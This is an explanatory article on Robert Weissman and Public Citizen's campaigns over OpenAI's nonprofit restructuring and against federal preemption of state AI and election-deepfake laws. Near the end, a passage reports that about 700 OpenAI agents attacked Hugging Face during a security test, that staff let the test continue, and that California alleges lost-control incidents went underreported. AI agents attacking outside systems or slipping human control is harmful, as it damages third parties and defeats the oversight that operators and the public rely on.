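# Robert Weissman and Public Citizen's campaigns on OpenAI and state AI laws

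## Who is Robert Weissman, and how does Public Citizen campaign on AI?

Robert Weissman is an American lawyer and the co-president of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group in Washington, D.C. In AI policy he is best known for two campaigns. One concerns OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. A charity formally controls OpenAI, and in six letters between January 2024 and September 2025, Weissman asked state attorneys general to dissolve that charity or make the company pay its value to independent charities. In the other campaign, Public Citizen opposes federal bills and orders that would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Weissman had worked on other industries for more than thirty years before these campaigns.

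### Career

Weissman grew up in Shaker Heights, Ohio, and graduated from Harvard College in 1989. He edited *Multinational Monitor*, a magazine about the conduct of global companies, from that year until 2009, and earned a Harvard law degree in 1995. From 1995 he also directed Essential Action, a group that campaigned against the abuses the magazine reported. Public Citizen's *Robert Weissman, Longtime Corporate Accountability Expert and Activist* (2009), which announced his appointment as president, and its current biography of him, *Robert Weissman*, both give these dates. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate who became famous in the 1960s for attacking unsafe cars, founded the magazine's parent organization and the Center for Study of Responsive Law, where Weissman worked as an attorney.

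As part of that work, Weissman advised governments on intellectual property and access to medicines. A patent lets a drug's owner keep cheaper copies off the market. Public Citizen credits him with helping to make HIV drugs available in developing countries, a cause many other groups also worked on. He was also a leader in organizing the 2000 protests in Washington against the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

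Weissman became president of Public Citizen, also founded by Nader, in September 2009, at 43. His stated priorities were climate change, health care, financial regulation and campaign finance, but not technology. He was sole president until 2024, when Lisa Gilbert, a lobbyist who had joined the group in 2010 and risen to executive vice president, became co-president, as The Hill's *Lobbying World* reported. Most of the statements on AI below predate that change and carry Weissman's name as president.

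### Why Weissman expects companies not to regulate themselves

When Weissman took office in 2009, months after the financial crisis, he said that Wall Street had caused the recession through "avarice and recklessness" and that the same institutions "continue to dominate the policymaking debate". In his writing about AI, he again argues that an industry has done harm and kept its influence over the people who write the rules.

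In September 2023, Weissman published *The Corporate Sabotage of America's Future* with Joan Claybrook, who was president of Public Citizen for 27 years. According to Public Citizen's summary, the book argues that giant corporations corrupt policy-making to block reforms that large majorities of Americans want. Public Citizen's release for the book puts the cost of four examples of what Weissman and Claybrook call corporate welfare, including the Trump tax cuts and limits on Medicare's power to negotiate drug prices, at $2 trillion over ten years. On this view, a voluntary promise is worth little because a company that stands to lose money from a rule will spend money to prevent it.

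Weissman made a different argument in his early statements on AI. In May 2023 President Biden's staff invited the chief executives of Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to the White House. Weissman responded in Public Citizen's *White House Action to Rein In AI a Good First Step* that the companies "need to be saved from themselves". He said that their developers knew the risks of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound on request), but that each company believed it could not slow down while its rivals kept going. This argument does not depend on the companies acting in bad faith. A company that holds a product back for testing may lose customers to one that does not, so none of them can wait unless a rule covers them all.

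The two arguments predict different behavior. Companies caught in a race should welcome a rule that binds everyone, while companies that corrupt policy-making should fight it. Later evidence gives some support to both arguments. At a closed Senate meeting in September 2023, every guest, including the heads of OpenAI and Meta, raised a hand when asked whether government should regulate AI. Two years later, according to Public Citizen, technology companies were campaigning hard to override state AI laws. A company can support regulation in general while opposing each specific rule, and Weissman's case for binding law is strongest against such a company.

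In *The Risks of AI and What We Can Do*, an article for Public Citizen's members, Weissman (2023) wrote that scenarios of self-aware machines "can't be dismissed out of hand" but that other threats were nearer and more certain. He listed lost jobs, help with designing bioweapons, and marketing by software that passes for human. He gave the most space to deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made recordings or images of something a person did not say or do. A fake released just before an election might leave the victim no time to deny it, and once voters know that fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Weissman saw the resulting loss of trust as a harm on top of all the others.

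Jennifer Huddleston, a technology policy researcher at the libertarian Cato Institute, looked at the same dangers but did not want new laws. She argued in late 2023 that using AI to intimidate voters is still voter intimidation, and that existing statutes already cover it in many cases. Public Citizen has partly conceded the point in its tactics, since it has asked officials in several campaigns to apply existing laws to AI.

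### Public Citizen and its methods

Nader founded Public Citizen in 1971, and the group has long claimed about 500,000 members and supporters. Supporters, foundations and publication sales fund it, according to the notice in its members' newsletter, Public Citizen News (2024), which offered membership for $20. InfluenceWatch's critical profile, *Public Citizen*, reports that the group spent a little over $2.4 million on federal lobbying from 2007 to 2018, on 460 bills. The conservative Capital Research Center runs the InfluenceWatch website. The spending comes to roughly $200,000 a year, a small sum in Washington, which helps explain why the group relies on inexpensive methods.

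Public Citizen's tactic that takes the fewest resources is writing a letter to an official. Officials don't have to answer, so a letter works best when the recipient already has the legal power to do what the group asks. The group also uses public pressure as part of this tactic. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence* lists both a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware about OpenAI and a press release with the same demand, published on September 12, 2025.

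Federal law lets anyone formally petition an agency to write, change or repeal a regulation. Public Citizen's *Big Tech* records that the group petitioned the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, in July 2023. It asked the commission to declare that an existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" by campaigns covers deceptive AI content. The following month the commission voted to take public comments, which opened a proceeding but did not commit the commissioners to any further action.

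Public Citizen writes model bills that state legislators can introduce with few changes. In August 2025 it published one on insurers' use of AI in decisions about health coverage, and in October another on chatbots that manipulate children. It also keeps a public tracker of state bills. A law's inclusion in such a list does not show that the group helped pass it. In early 2024, a passage in Public Citizen News (2024) about the group's work with legislators named five states that had passed bills on election deepfakes, but two of them, Texas and California, had first passed such laws in 2019, before generative AI became a campaign issue for the group.

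Public Citizen draws its arguments from research reports. J.B. Branch, a colleague of Weissman's, cited several in the footnotes to testimony before a House committee in December 2025 (Branch, 2025). They include *Sorry in Advance!*, by Rick Claypool and Cheyenne Hunt (April 2023), and *A.I. Joe*, on military AI, by Weissman and Savannah Wooten (February 2024). The group also builds coalitions. Its first AI event, in April 2023, was a meeting called "Hit Pause" with Representative Ted Lieu of California and policy experts.

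Lawsuits are the only method Public Citizen uses that can force an opponent to respond. It has had its own law office, the Litigation Group, since 1972, and in November 2023 one of its lawyers gave the office's 66th argument before the Supreme Court. A suit can succeed without a judgment, as when the Litigation Group and two public health organizations sued the federal workplace safety agency for dropping a requirement that employers send in detailed injury records. The agency restored the requirement in July 2023, while the case was still pending. The group counts that as a win, though no court had ordered it and a new administration had taken over the agency in the meantime. In November 2026 the group joined its boldest AI case, a suit to stop five companies from developing more advanced models.

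### What the group asked of Washington in 2023 and 2024

During these two years, Weissman judged each federal step on AI by whether a regulator or court could enforce it against a company, and he found that none met that test.

At the time of the White House meeting in May 2023, the main federal statement of AI principles was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The 2022 document sets out protections against harms such as discriminatory algorithms, but it carries no penalties. The executives agreed to public evaluations of their companies' compliance with it. Weissman called this useful and asked Congress to make the principles enforceable by law. He also wanted a pause in the release of new generative AI until regulations were in place. By September, fifteen companies had signed a further set of promises to test and label their products, again with no penalty for breaking them.

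Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 went further, and Weissman liked much of it. He praised its provisions on racial bias, labels for AI-made content, safety testing and monopoly in Public Citizen's *Biden’s New Executive Order Is a Commendable First Step In Regulating AI*. He also saw promise in using government purchasing to influence companies, since those that want federal contracts have to meet federal terms. But he said the order was "only a first step" and no substitute for agency rules and acts of Congress. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can impose duties on private companies only where an existing statute allows, and the next president can cancel it. Donald Trump did so on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

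Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues hosted nine private "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023 to prepare for legislation. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists the guests. About sixty percent of those at the first forum were well-known figures from large technology companies, and senators could not ask questions. Later sessions were more mixed. Of the 108 people who attended the first six forums, 44 came from industry and nearly forty from civil society. The 21 guests at a later forum on national security included two civil liberties groups and one union. Miller's lists for the second to the ninth forums include nobody from Public Citizen.

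Shortly before Schumer's working group published its conclusions, Public Citizen and four partners, among them the AFL-CIO's technology institute and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, wrote to Schumer and Senator Mike Rounds. Public Citizen's *Five Leading Consumer, Workers’ Rights and Tech Groups Call for Comprehensive Guardrails* lists four things the groups wanted in any legislation: enforceable rules for developing and deploying AI, protections for workers and unions, a bar on discriminatory uses, and measures against election deepfakes. In an accompanying statement, Gilbert called unchecked AI "an existential threat to consumers, workers, and our democracy".

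On May 15, 2024, the senators published a 31-page "roadmap" that encouraged committees to consider various kinds of legislation and proposed at least $32 billion a year for nondefense AI. Roll Call's *Senate AI road map potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024) reported that the industry cheered the figure. In Public Citizen's *Senate AI Roadmap Identifies Critical Threats. Now, Congress Must Act*, Weissman said the document described the issues well but, with few exceptions, endorsed no specific solutions. He rejected the idea that the country had to choose between innovation and regulation, and said the useful question was "innovation for whom".

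Kak and Myers West, who direct the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, were harsher. They called the forums a "stalling tactic" that had diverted the momentum for regulation into a closed process. Lawfare reported that Schumer defended the roadmap as a way to inform committees, which might produce bipartisan bills by the end of the year.

Weissman had named a bill on political deepfakes as a first test. The Senate Rules Committee took it up the day Schumer's roadmap appeared and approved it, but the full Senate never passed it. That summer Weissman's colleague Richard Anthony urged senators to pass two more bills, one on accountability for high-impact AI systems and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which targets the posting of intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. Neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025, though the next Congress passed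 the TAKE IT DOWN Act within months.

Weissman's own requests had a weakness similar to the one he found in the roadmap. His statement on it lists a dozen or so harms, from biased housing decisions to autonomous weapons, but backs legislation on only one of them. He wanted binding rules on health algorithms and fraud, for example, but did not say what those rules should require. The 2025 model bills that he and his colleagues wrote for the states are far more specific.

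### The state law behind both campaigns

State law matters to Weissman because some of it already binds AI companies. Much of the power to enforce it belongs to the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, whom voters elect in most states.

An attorney general enforces the laws that protect consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices. The office can investigate a company, demand documents, and sue for penalties or an order to stop.

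For charities, the attorney general's role is closer to that of a guardian. A charity has no shareholders, and the people it exists to help usually have no right to sue it, so the law makes the attorney general responsible for keeping its assets devoted to charitable purposes. An attorney general who finds that a charity's directors have failed to keep them so devoted can ask a court to remove the directors, undo a transaction or, in an extreme case, dissolve the charity and transfer its property to another. Delaware's attorney general has a claim to supervise OpenAI's charity because it is incorporated there, and California's does because it operates there.

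A public benefit corporation is a business, although its name sounds like a charity's. It can pay dividends, and investors can sell its shares at a profit. Unlike the directors of an ordinary company, its directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects alongside shareholders' financial interests. In Delaware, where OpenAI's business has held this status since October 2025, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and they generally need to own at least two percent of the stock. A customer who thinks the company is neglecting its purpose has no claim under that law. It therefore matters a great deal whether a given asset belongs to the charity or the business.

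Public Citizen's other campaign is about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can set a floor that states may exceed or a ceiling that they may not. The federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour is a floor, and California requires more than twice that. Airline regulation works as a ceiling, because a 1978 statute forbids states to regulate airlines' prices, routes and services. If Congress required every chatbot to disclose that it is a machine, a floor would let a state also require chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis line, while a ceiling would override that state requirement.

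The group can therefore oppose preemption and still want national rules, and it has kept asking for them. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Reject Deregulation and Pass Enforceable Federal Protections* (2025), a statement to a Senate subcommittee on President Trump's AI Action Plan, makes both demands in its title.

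## What did Weissman ask the attorneys general to do about OpenAI, and what did they do?

OpenAI began as a charity in 2015. Four years later its directors created a business, OpenAI For-Profit, to raise money from investors. The charity, OpenAI Nonprofit, kept the legal power to run the business. Weissman based all six of his letters on the claim that since November 2023 the business has in practice run the charity.

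### The argument of the first letter

Weissman sent the first letter to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, on January 9, 2024. *Letter to California Attorney General on OpenAI’s Nonprofit Status* began with the purpose OpenAI Nonprofit had registered with the state, which was to do research to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Weissman argued that if profit now came first, the charity was failing in its legal duty.

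His main evidence was the charity board's dismissal of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on November 17, 2023. The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, the largest investor in the business, offered to hire Altman and everyone else at OpenAI. Employees, who stood to make money from a planned share sale that the firing had put at risk, threatened to resign in large numbers. Within four days the board agreed to bring Altman back. The directors who had reportedly voted against him left, and Microsoft gained an observer seat on the board. Weissman concluded that the business had replaced the directors who tried to use the charity's authority over it.

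This evidence justifies suspicion but does not prove the case. Weissman acknowledged that the board's motives were unclear and that he did not know exactly how OpenAI was organized. The charity's board never formally gave up its power over the business. It lost one fight under heavy pressure, but that does not show it could never win another. Weissman asked Bonta to investigate, and to seek dissolution if the facts supported it.

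Weissman proposed using section 6510 of the California Corporations Code, which allows a charity to be dissolved if it has failed to carry out its purposes or its managers have persistently mismanaged it. California law treats everything a charity owns as held in trust for its purpose, so the property would have to go to another charity with similar aims. He suggested foundations for AI ethics and safety.

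Weissman cited Blue Cross of California as a precedent. It was a nonprofit health insurer that moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary, and the state required it to distribute their full value, over $3.2 billion, to health foundations. The case is a good guide to who should receive the money when charitable assets pass into private ownership, but it is less relevant to OpenAI's final plan, in which the charity kept its subsidiary but may have lost control of it.

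### What Weissman added in March and June 2024

On March 5, Weissman wrote about the OpenAI Startup Fund in *Follow Up Letter to California Attorney General on OpenAI’s Nonprofit Status*. OpenAI managed the $175 million venture fund, but Altman personally owned it. OpenAI called the arrangement temporary, and Altman gave up ownership that month. Weissman also drew on a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, had just filed against OpenAI. Musk pointed out that the charity's board decides when OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's license did not cover AGI, so a board friendly to investors would have a reason never to declare that OpenAI had built it.

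The June 6 letter was about safety. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on the long-term dangers of AI, had resigned in May, and OpenAI had disbanded the team less than a year after promising it a fifth of the company's computing power. Weissman (2024), in *June 2024 Follow Up Letter to California Attorney General*, quoted Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also quoted Helen Toner, a director who had left after Altman's return, as saying that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Toner's account is stronger evidence than Altman's firing, since directors cannot supervise a business that does not tell them what it is doing. Weissman added that Altman owned stakes in companies that did business with OpenAI, though OpenAI said Altman had recused himself from talks with one of them, according to press reports.

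### How much was the charity worth?

In September 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to end the charity's control of the business. The attorneys general would then need a price for what the charity was giving up, and Weissman proposed one in Public Citizen's *Fourth Letter to California Attorney General Rob Bonta*, dated September 30.

The charity had little money of its own, and the size of its shareholding was not public, but it controlled a company that investors were about to value at $150 billion. When one company buys another, it usually pays more than the market value of the shares, and the extra is called the control premium. Weissman put the normal premium at 20 to 30 percent of the whole company's value. For OpenAI, that is $30 billion to $45 billion, and he used the lower figure as a minimum.

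He argued that the buyer should also pay the charity for any shares it owned and for the removal of the profit cap. OpenAI had limited its first investors to 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and any excess went to the charity. The new investors reportedly wanted the cap removed. Weissman also thought the premium itself should be at or above the normal range, because a buyer would gain the freedom to pursue profit as well as the power to choose managers.

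The calculation is useful as a rough minimum but has two weaknesses. The percentages come from sales of ordinary companies, whose previous owners were already trying to make money. The $150 billion price also reportedly depended on removing the cap, so it may already have included some of the value that Weissman wanted to add. A better method is to compare what investors would pay for OpenAI with and without the charity's restrictions, which Weissman did for the cap a year later. By then Musk had offered $97.4 billion for the charity's assets, over three times Weissman's minimum, but he was suing to stop the restructuring and had a motive to drive up the price.

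### Proposals for AGI

Weissman argued in the same letter that money alone could not replace the charity, because its founders had wanted to keep AGI out of the hands of one or a few companies. He proposed that OpenAI fund an independent board of experts, answerable to California's attorney general, to define AGI. OpenAI would report its progress to the board twice a year, and the board would publish short findings and give the attorney general fuller ones.

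If the experts decided that OpenAI had built AGI, Weissman saw "a strong argument" for transferring the technology to the State of California, which would manage and license it. At a minimum, he wanted OpenAI to license it free of charge to California and the federal government, and to let them pass it on to users who could guarantee its safe use.

Outside experts would solve the problem Musk had identified, since they would gain nothing by delaying the announcement. The transfer is much harder to defend, because California had no agency able to run such a system and investors might refuse to finance technology that the state would take over once it succeeded. Weissman himself called the plan "unorthodox and complicated".

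### OpenAI's changes of plan

By December 2024, press reports indicated that OpenAI's business would pay the charity to give up control of it, and that the charity would continue to operate. Weissman wanted the payment to go to a new charity instead. In Public Citizen's *OpenAI’s For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise*, dated December 17, he argued that the business and the existing charity could not bargain honestly, because Altman ran the business and sat on the charity's board. OpenAI was also discussing whether to give Altman shares. A payment of $30 billion would probably come in shares, which would make the existing charity a major owner of the business it had failed to control.

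This was the first letter Weissman also addressed to Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general. Normally only the state that created a corporation can dissolve it, and Weissman cited a Delaware statute that lets the attorney general seek to revoke the charter of a corporation that misuses its powers. The statute gave his demand for dissolution a stronger legal basis than California law alone.

Ten days later OpenAI confirmed its plan for a public benefit corporation to run the business and for the charity to hold shares in it and fund work in health care, education and science. In Public Citizen's *OpenAI Restructuring Plan Must Require Payback of Assets’ Value to Independent Charity*, Weissman said that the attorneys general should set the price themselves rather than rely on advisers OpenAI chose.

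Weissman was one of many objectors. Musk was fighting the conversion in court, and Meta had urged Bonta to stop it, as The Markup (2025) reported. In April 2025 a coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labor groups petitioned Bonta, and a group that included former OpenAI employees published its own letter.

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI dropped the plan to separate its charity from its business. The charity would keep control of the business, which would become a public benefit corporation, and would receive shares in exchange for the profit cap. Ten days later, OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petitioners had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. In a Public Citizen statement, Weissman criticized the new plan as a commitment to the status quo. He wanted the business to become independent after paying a new charity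 fair market value, which he now put at close to $100 billion.

Weissman sent his sixth letter, Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, on September 12, the day after OpenAI announced that the charity's stake would be worth $100 billion. He urged the attorneys general to reject the plan, dissolve the charity and give its assets to independent charities. If they allowed the restructuring, he wanted them at least to send the payment somewhere other than the OpenAI charity. He doubted that $100 billion was enough, because OpenAI's estimated value had risen from $86 billion to $500 billion in under two years and he attributed much of the rise to the expected end of the profit cap. He argued that the minimum should be the difference between $500 billion and what OpenAI would be worth with the cap still in place, but he did not estimate that difference. He also cited new evidence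 of a profit motive, including OpenAI's lobbying for federal preemption of state AI laws.

### What the attorneys general secured

Bonta and Jennings conditionally allowed the restructuring to go ahead on October 28, 2025. Jennings had opened a review a year earlier in response to news of the planned conversion, and hired the investment bank Moelis to advise on the finances. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI gave up its original plan after "engagement and prompting" by both attorneys general. This shows that they contributed to the change, but not whether Weissman did.

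The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the main terms. Only the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business. On safety and security matters, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation's board can halt a model's release, and the committee's chair may not sit on the board of the business. OpenAI must give Bonta 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, and its senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter.

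| Weissman's demand | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Dissolve OpenAI Nonprofit | It continues as the OpenAI Foundation |
| Pay independent charities | The shares went to the Foundation |
| Have the attorneys general set the price | Delaware hired its own adviser; California relied on information from OpenAI, including that the deal was financially fair |
| Pay for the lost profit cap | The Foundation holds 26 percent of the business and may receive more shares |
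| Expert board on AGI, with transfer or free licenses | Neither; the business must publish a yearly report on its mission |

Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, put the value of the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone*. That is the market value of shares in a company worth $500 billion, and the charity did not give up control to get them. It is therefore not comparable to the $30 billion Weissman had asked for, which was the minimum price for giving up control of the company when it was worth $150 billion. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, explained that a special class of share lets the Foundation control the board even if it sells its entire 26 percent stake. By Weissman's 2024 method, control of a $500 billion company would be worth another $100 billion to $150 billion. He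 also separated the shares from control in Public Citizen's *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is ‘Impermissible’*, where he counted the $130 billion "plus the value of its independent controlling interest".

Outsiders cannot work out whether $130 billion was a fair price for the cap, or what the charity gained or lost, because OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the old caps or the size of a warrant the Foundation also received. The warrant gives the Foundation a right to additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

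### Should the charity survive?

In a statement on the day of the deal, Weissman again called for dissolution. He predicted that the Foundation would leave its power over the business "dormant" and give away money in ways that suited the company. OpenAI argued that the restructuring strengthened the charity by keeping it in control and giving it a fortune to spend before AGI arrives.

Fortune contrasted the nonprofits' petition, which concentrated on the price, with the April 2025 open letter from Not For Private Gain, the group that includes former OpenAI employees. The former employees thought no sum could replace a charity with the legal power to stop a dangerous product. After the deal, the group's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result contrary to the charity's mission but much better than the December 2024 plan. The group regretted the loss of the profit caps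 and of the charity's right to govern AGI, and noted that shareholders could now remove some directors of the business by a two-thirds vote.

Its best argument against a sale of control is that the attorneys general supervise charities, so they can influence decisions inside OpenAI only as far as a charity makes them. They would lose that influence if the business bought its independence, as Weissman proposed in May 2025. In September he proposed instead that new charities take over the controlling interest, which would preserve the attorneys general's influence. But a new charity would face the same threat that defeated the old board, because employees could still leave and investors could still back them. Weissman had written in March 2024 that it was "very hard to imagine any future board" restoring the nonprofit purpose. He did not explain why a board of newcomers would do better.

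A year of the new arrangement has produced evidence for both sides. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that nobody resisted. This counts against Weissman's claim that there was "no evidence whatsoever" of the charity exerting control, although the dates of the requests and the reasons for them are unknown. But in July 2026, during a security test, about 700 OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) found that OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test in June but had advised that stopping it was not required. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the safety committee. The group also found no sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help oversee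 the business.

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the business and so have duties to it. The exceptions are Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for a second director without a seat on that board. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that has pressed Bonta about the restructuring since 2025, concluded in its October 2026 *OpenAI Report Card* that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement but not its intent. The nine can outvote the other two, and when they judge whether the business is neglecting the mission, they are judging their own work. Weissman's criticism holds up well on this point, but the attorneys general could address the overlap directly without getting rid of the charity. They could push for a majority of directors with no role in the business, which would also keep the power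 to halt a release.

### California's suit of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, Bonta did sue both the Foundation and the business, but under different laws and over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, and that it acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators while publicly disclosing 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

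The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights the public shares. Both apply to companies that have never had a charity, whereas a charity case would depend on whether the Foundation's directors had failed in their duty to its mission. The 2025 agreement does not bar the suit, since both sides reserved their rights in other litigation.

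The remedies differ too. Bonta wants orders to stop the practices, surrender of any profits from them, restitution, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. Ten thousand violations by each defendant would cost a total of $50 million in penalties, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size, so the orders and surrendered profits could matter more. None of these remedies would dissolve the Foundation or transfer its shares. But if Bonta proves that OpenAI ignored warnings about its agents, Weissman will have better evidence for a charity case than he had in 2024, because the directors have since agreed to put the mission first in such decisions.

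## Why does Public Citizen want states free to regulate AI, and has it prevailed?

Public Citizen defends state AI laws because states have written binding rules while Congress has written very few. So far, states have kept the power to do so. President Trump and Republican leaders in Congress have tried since May 2025 to override the state laws, but Congress had passed none of their proposals by December 2026. The group also wants a federal floor, which it has not won. Federal judges have struck down election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii that resemble the one Public Citizen promotes.

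### Election deepfakes: two federal agencies

The Federal Election Commission answered the group's 2023 petition in September 2024. It declined to write a new regulation but issued an interpretation that the ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" applies whatever technology a campaign uses. Public Citizen got the reading of the law it wanted, but the law is narrow. It covers candidates and their agents who pretend to speak for an opponent, and anyone who poses as a campaign to raise money. It does not cover an independent group that posts a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe.

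The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephones and broadcasting, moved faster. In January 2024, a robocall imitating President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary. Within three weeks, the commission declared that AI voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on telephone calls, so callers need consent to use them. It later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million. The case supports Huddleston's argument that old laws can cover new kinds of deception, but the 1991 law applies only to phone calls.

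### The model bill and the state laws

Public Citizen was also promoting legislation in the states. It launched a tracker of state bills in November 2023, and it offers legislators a text to copy, the *Model State Law on Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes in Election Communications*. The model bill forbids anyone to distribute a deceptive fake of a candidate or party within 90 days of an election if they know or should have known that it is one. The ban does not apply to satire or to material labeled as made or altered by AI. A candidate shown in a fake can ask a court to stop its distribution.

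The election agency can also fine the distributor, but only up to $1,000 in most cases and $10,000 for a repeat offense within five years. A well-funded campaign could treat the fine as an advertising cost. The court order is the more serious threat, though it may come too late to stop a fake released the weekend before an election.

Five states had election deepfake laws before 2024 and 25 had them by May 2025, according to Public Citizen. Its *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* announced that Maryland had become the thirtieth a year later. Public Citizen's *Tracker*, last updated on October 21, 2026, adds Louisiana for a total of 31, which excludes a Hawaii law that a court struck down and a Massachusetts law that expired. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) reported a slightly lower count from the National Conference of State Legislatures, with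 laws in effect in 29 states in August, before California replaced the one it had lost in court.

It is hard to tell how many of these laws the group influenced. Ilana Beller, an organizer at Public Citizen, testified to Vermont legislators in February 2025, and Vermont enacted a law in March 2026, but many other people also wanted one. Similar wording doesn't prove influence either, because the group's model bill shares much of its language with a law California passed in 2019. Beller's presentation, *AI Election Deepfakes* (2025), described such legislation as covering only people who "knowingly circulate" a deepfake, whereas the model bill also covers those who should have known.

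### Would the model bill survive a free speech challenge?

California lost two election deepfake laws in August 2025. One of them, AB 2655, required large online platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. In the *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post. An existing federal law therefore preempted a state AI law without any moratorium on such laws.

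The other, AB 2839, applied to the people who distributed the material, as the model bill does. In the same court's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. But a law that restricts political speech because of its content must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to use the least restrictive means available. Mendez found that California had not, because defamation law already gave candidates a remedy and the state could answer fakes with fact-checking and public education. He also objected that the law punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one, and that it let anyone who received a fake sue for damages.

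The model bill avoids some of these faults. It lets only the candidate shown sue, it exempts satire without requiring a label, and its ban on deceiving voters could cover a flattering fake as well as a damaging one. But it would probably still fail under the reasoning of two judges. In January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's law, although it too exempted labeled material. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes her reasoning that Hawaii had punished a speculative risk of harm and had not shown that voter education or existing laws would work less well. The model bill also requires no actual harm, only an intent to injure or deceive, and Judge Mendez had already held that an intent to deceive is not enough.

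Their rulings do not bind courts in other states. A federal appeals court left Minnesota's ban in force in February 2026, though only because the challenger had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The judges' doubts about whether these laws are necessary have some support outside the courts. *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025), from the free-market R Street Institute, found little evidence that AI affected the 2024 campaign as much as people had feared.

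California has since enacted a narrower law, AB 502 (text in GovBuddy's *AB 502*, 2026), which took effect on September 19, 2026, in time for the midterm elections. It applies for 30 days before an election instead of 120, exempts content that a reasonable person would recognize as satire, and no longer lets any recipient sue. It still does not require proof that a fake harmed anyone, so part of Mendez's objection remains.

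### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans added a moratorium on state AI laws to that year's budget bill. It would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The moratorium exempted laws that helped companies deploy AI and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. It also had an exemption for criminal laws, which the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, called narrow. States could still have prosecuted people who used AI to commit fraud and enforced general bans on job discrimination, but they could not have required employers to test hiring software for bias.

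The House passed the bill by one vote. In the Senate, budget bills need only a simple majority, but each provision has to concern federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban so that states would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to receive certain federal broadband funds.

The proposal divided both parties. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation* notes that Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, supported it along with Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce, while Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene opposed it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried about her state's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on subjects such as child safety and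 artists' rights, unless those laws placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

J.B. Branch, who spoke for Public Citizen through most of this fight, called the revision a "Trojan horse". In Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'* (2025), Branch argued that the burden clause made the exemptions meaningless. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) read the clause similarly but more cautiously, writing that states "arguably" still could not enforce the exempted laws. EPIC's reading is safer because courts would have had to decide law by law which burdens were undue, even though a rule that makes companies change their products burdens them by design.

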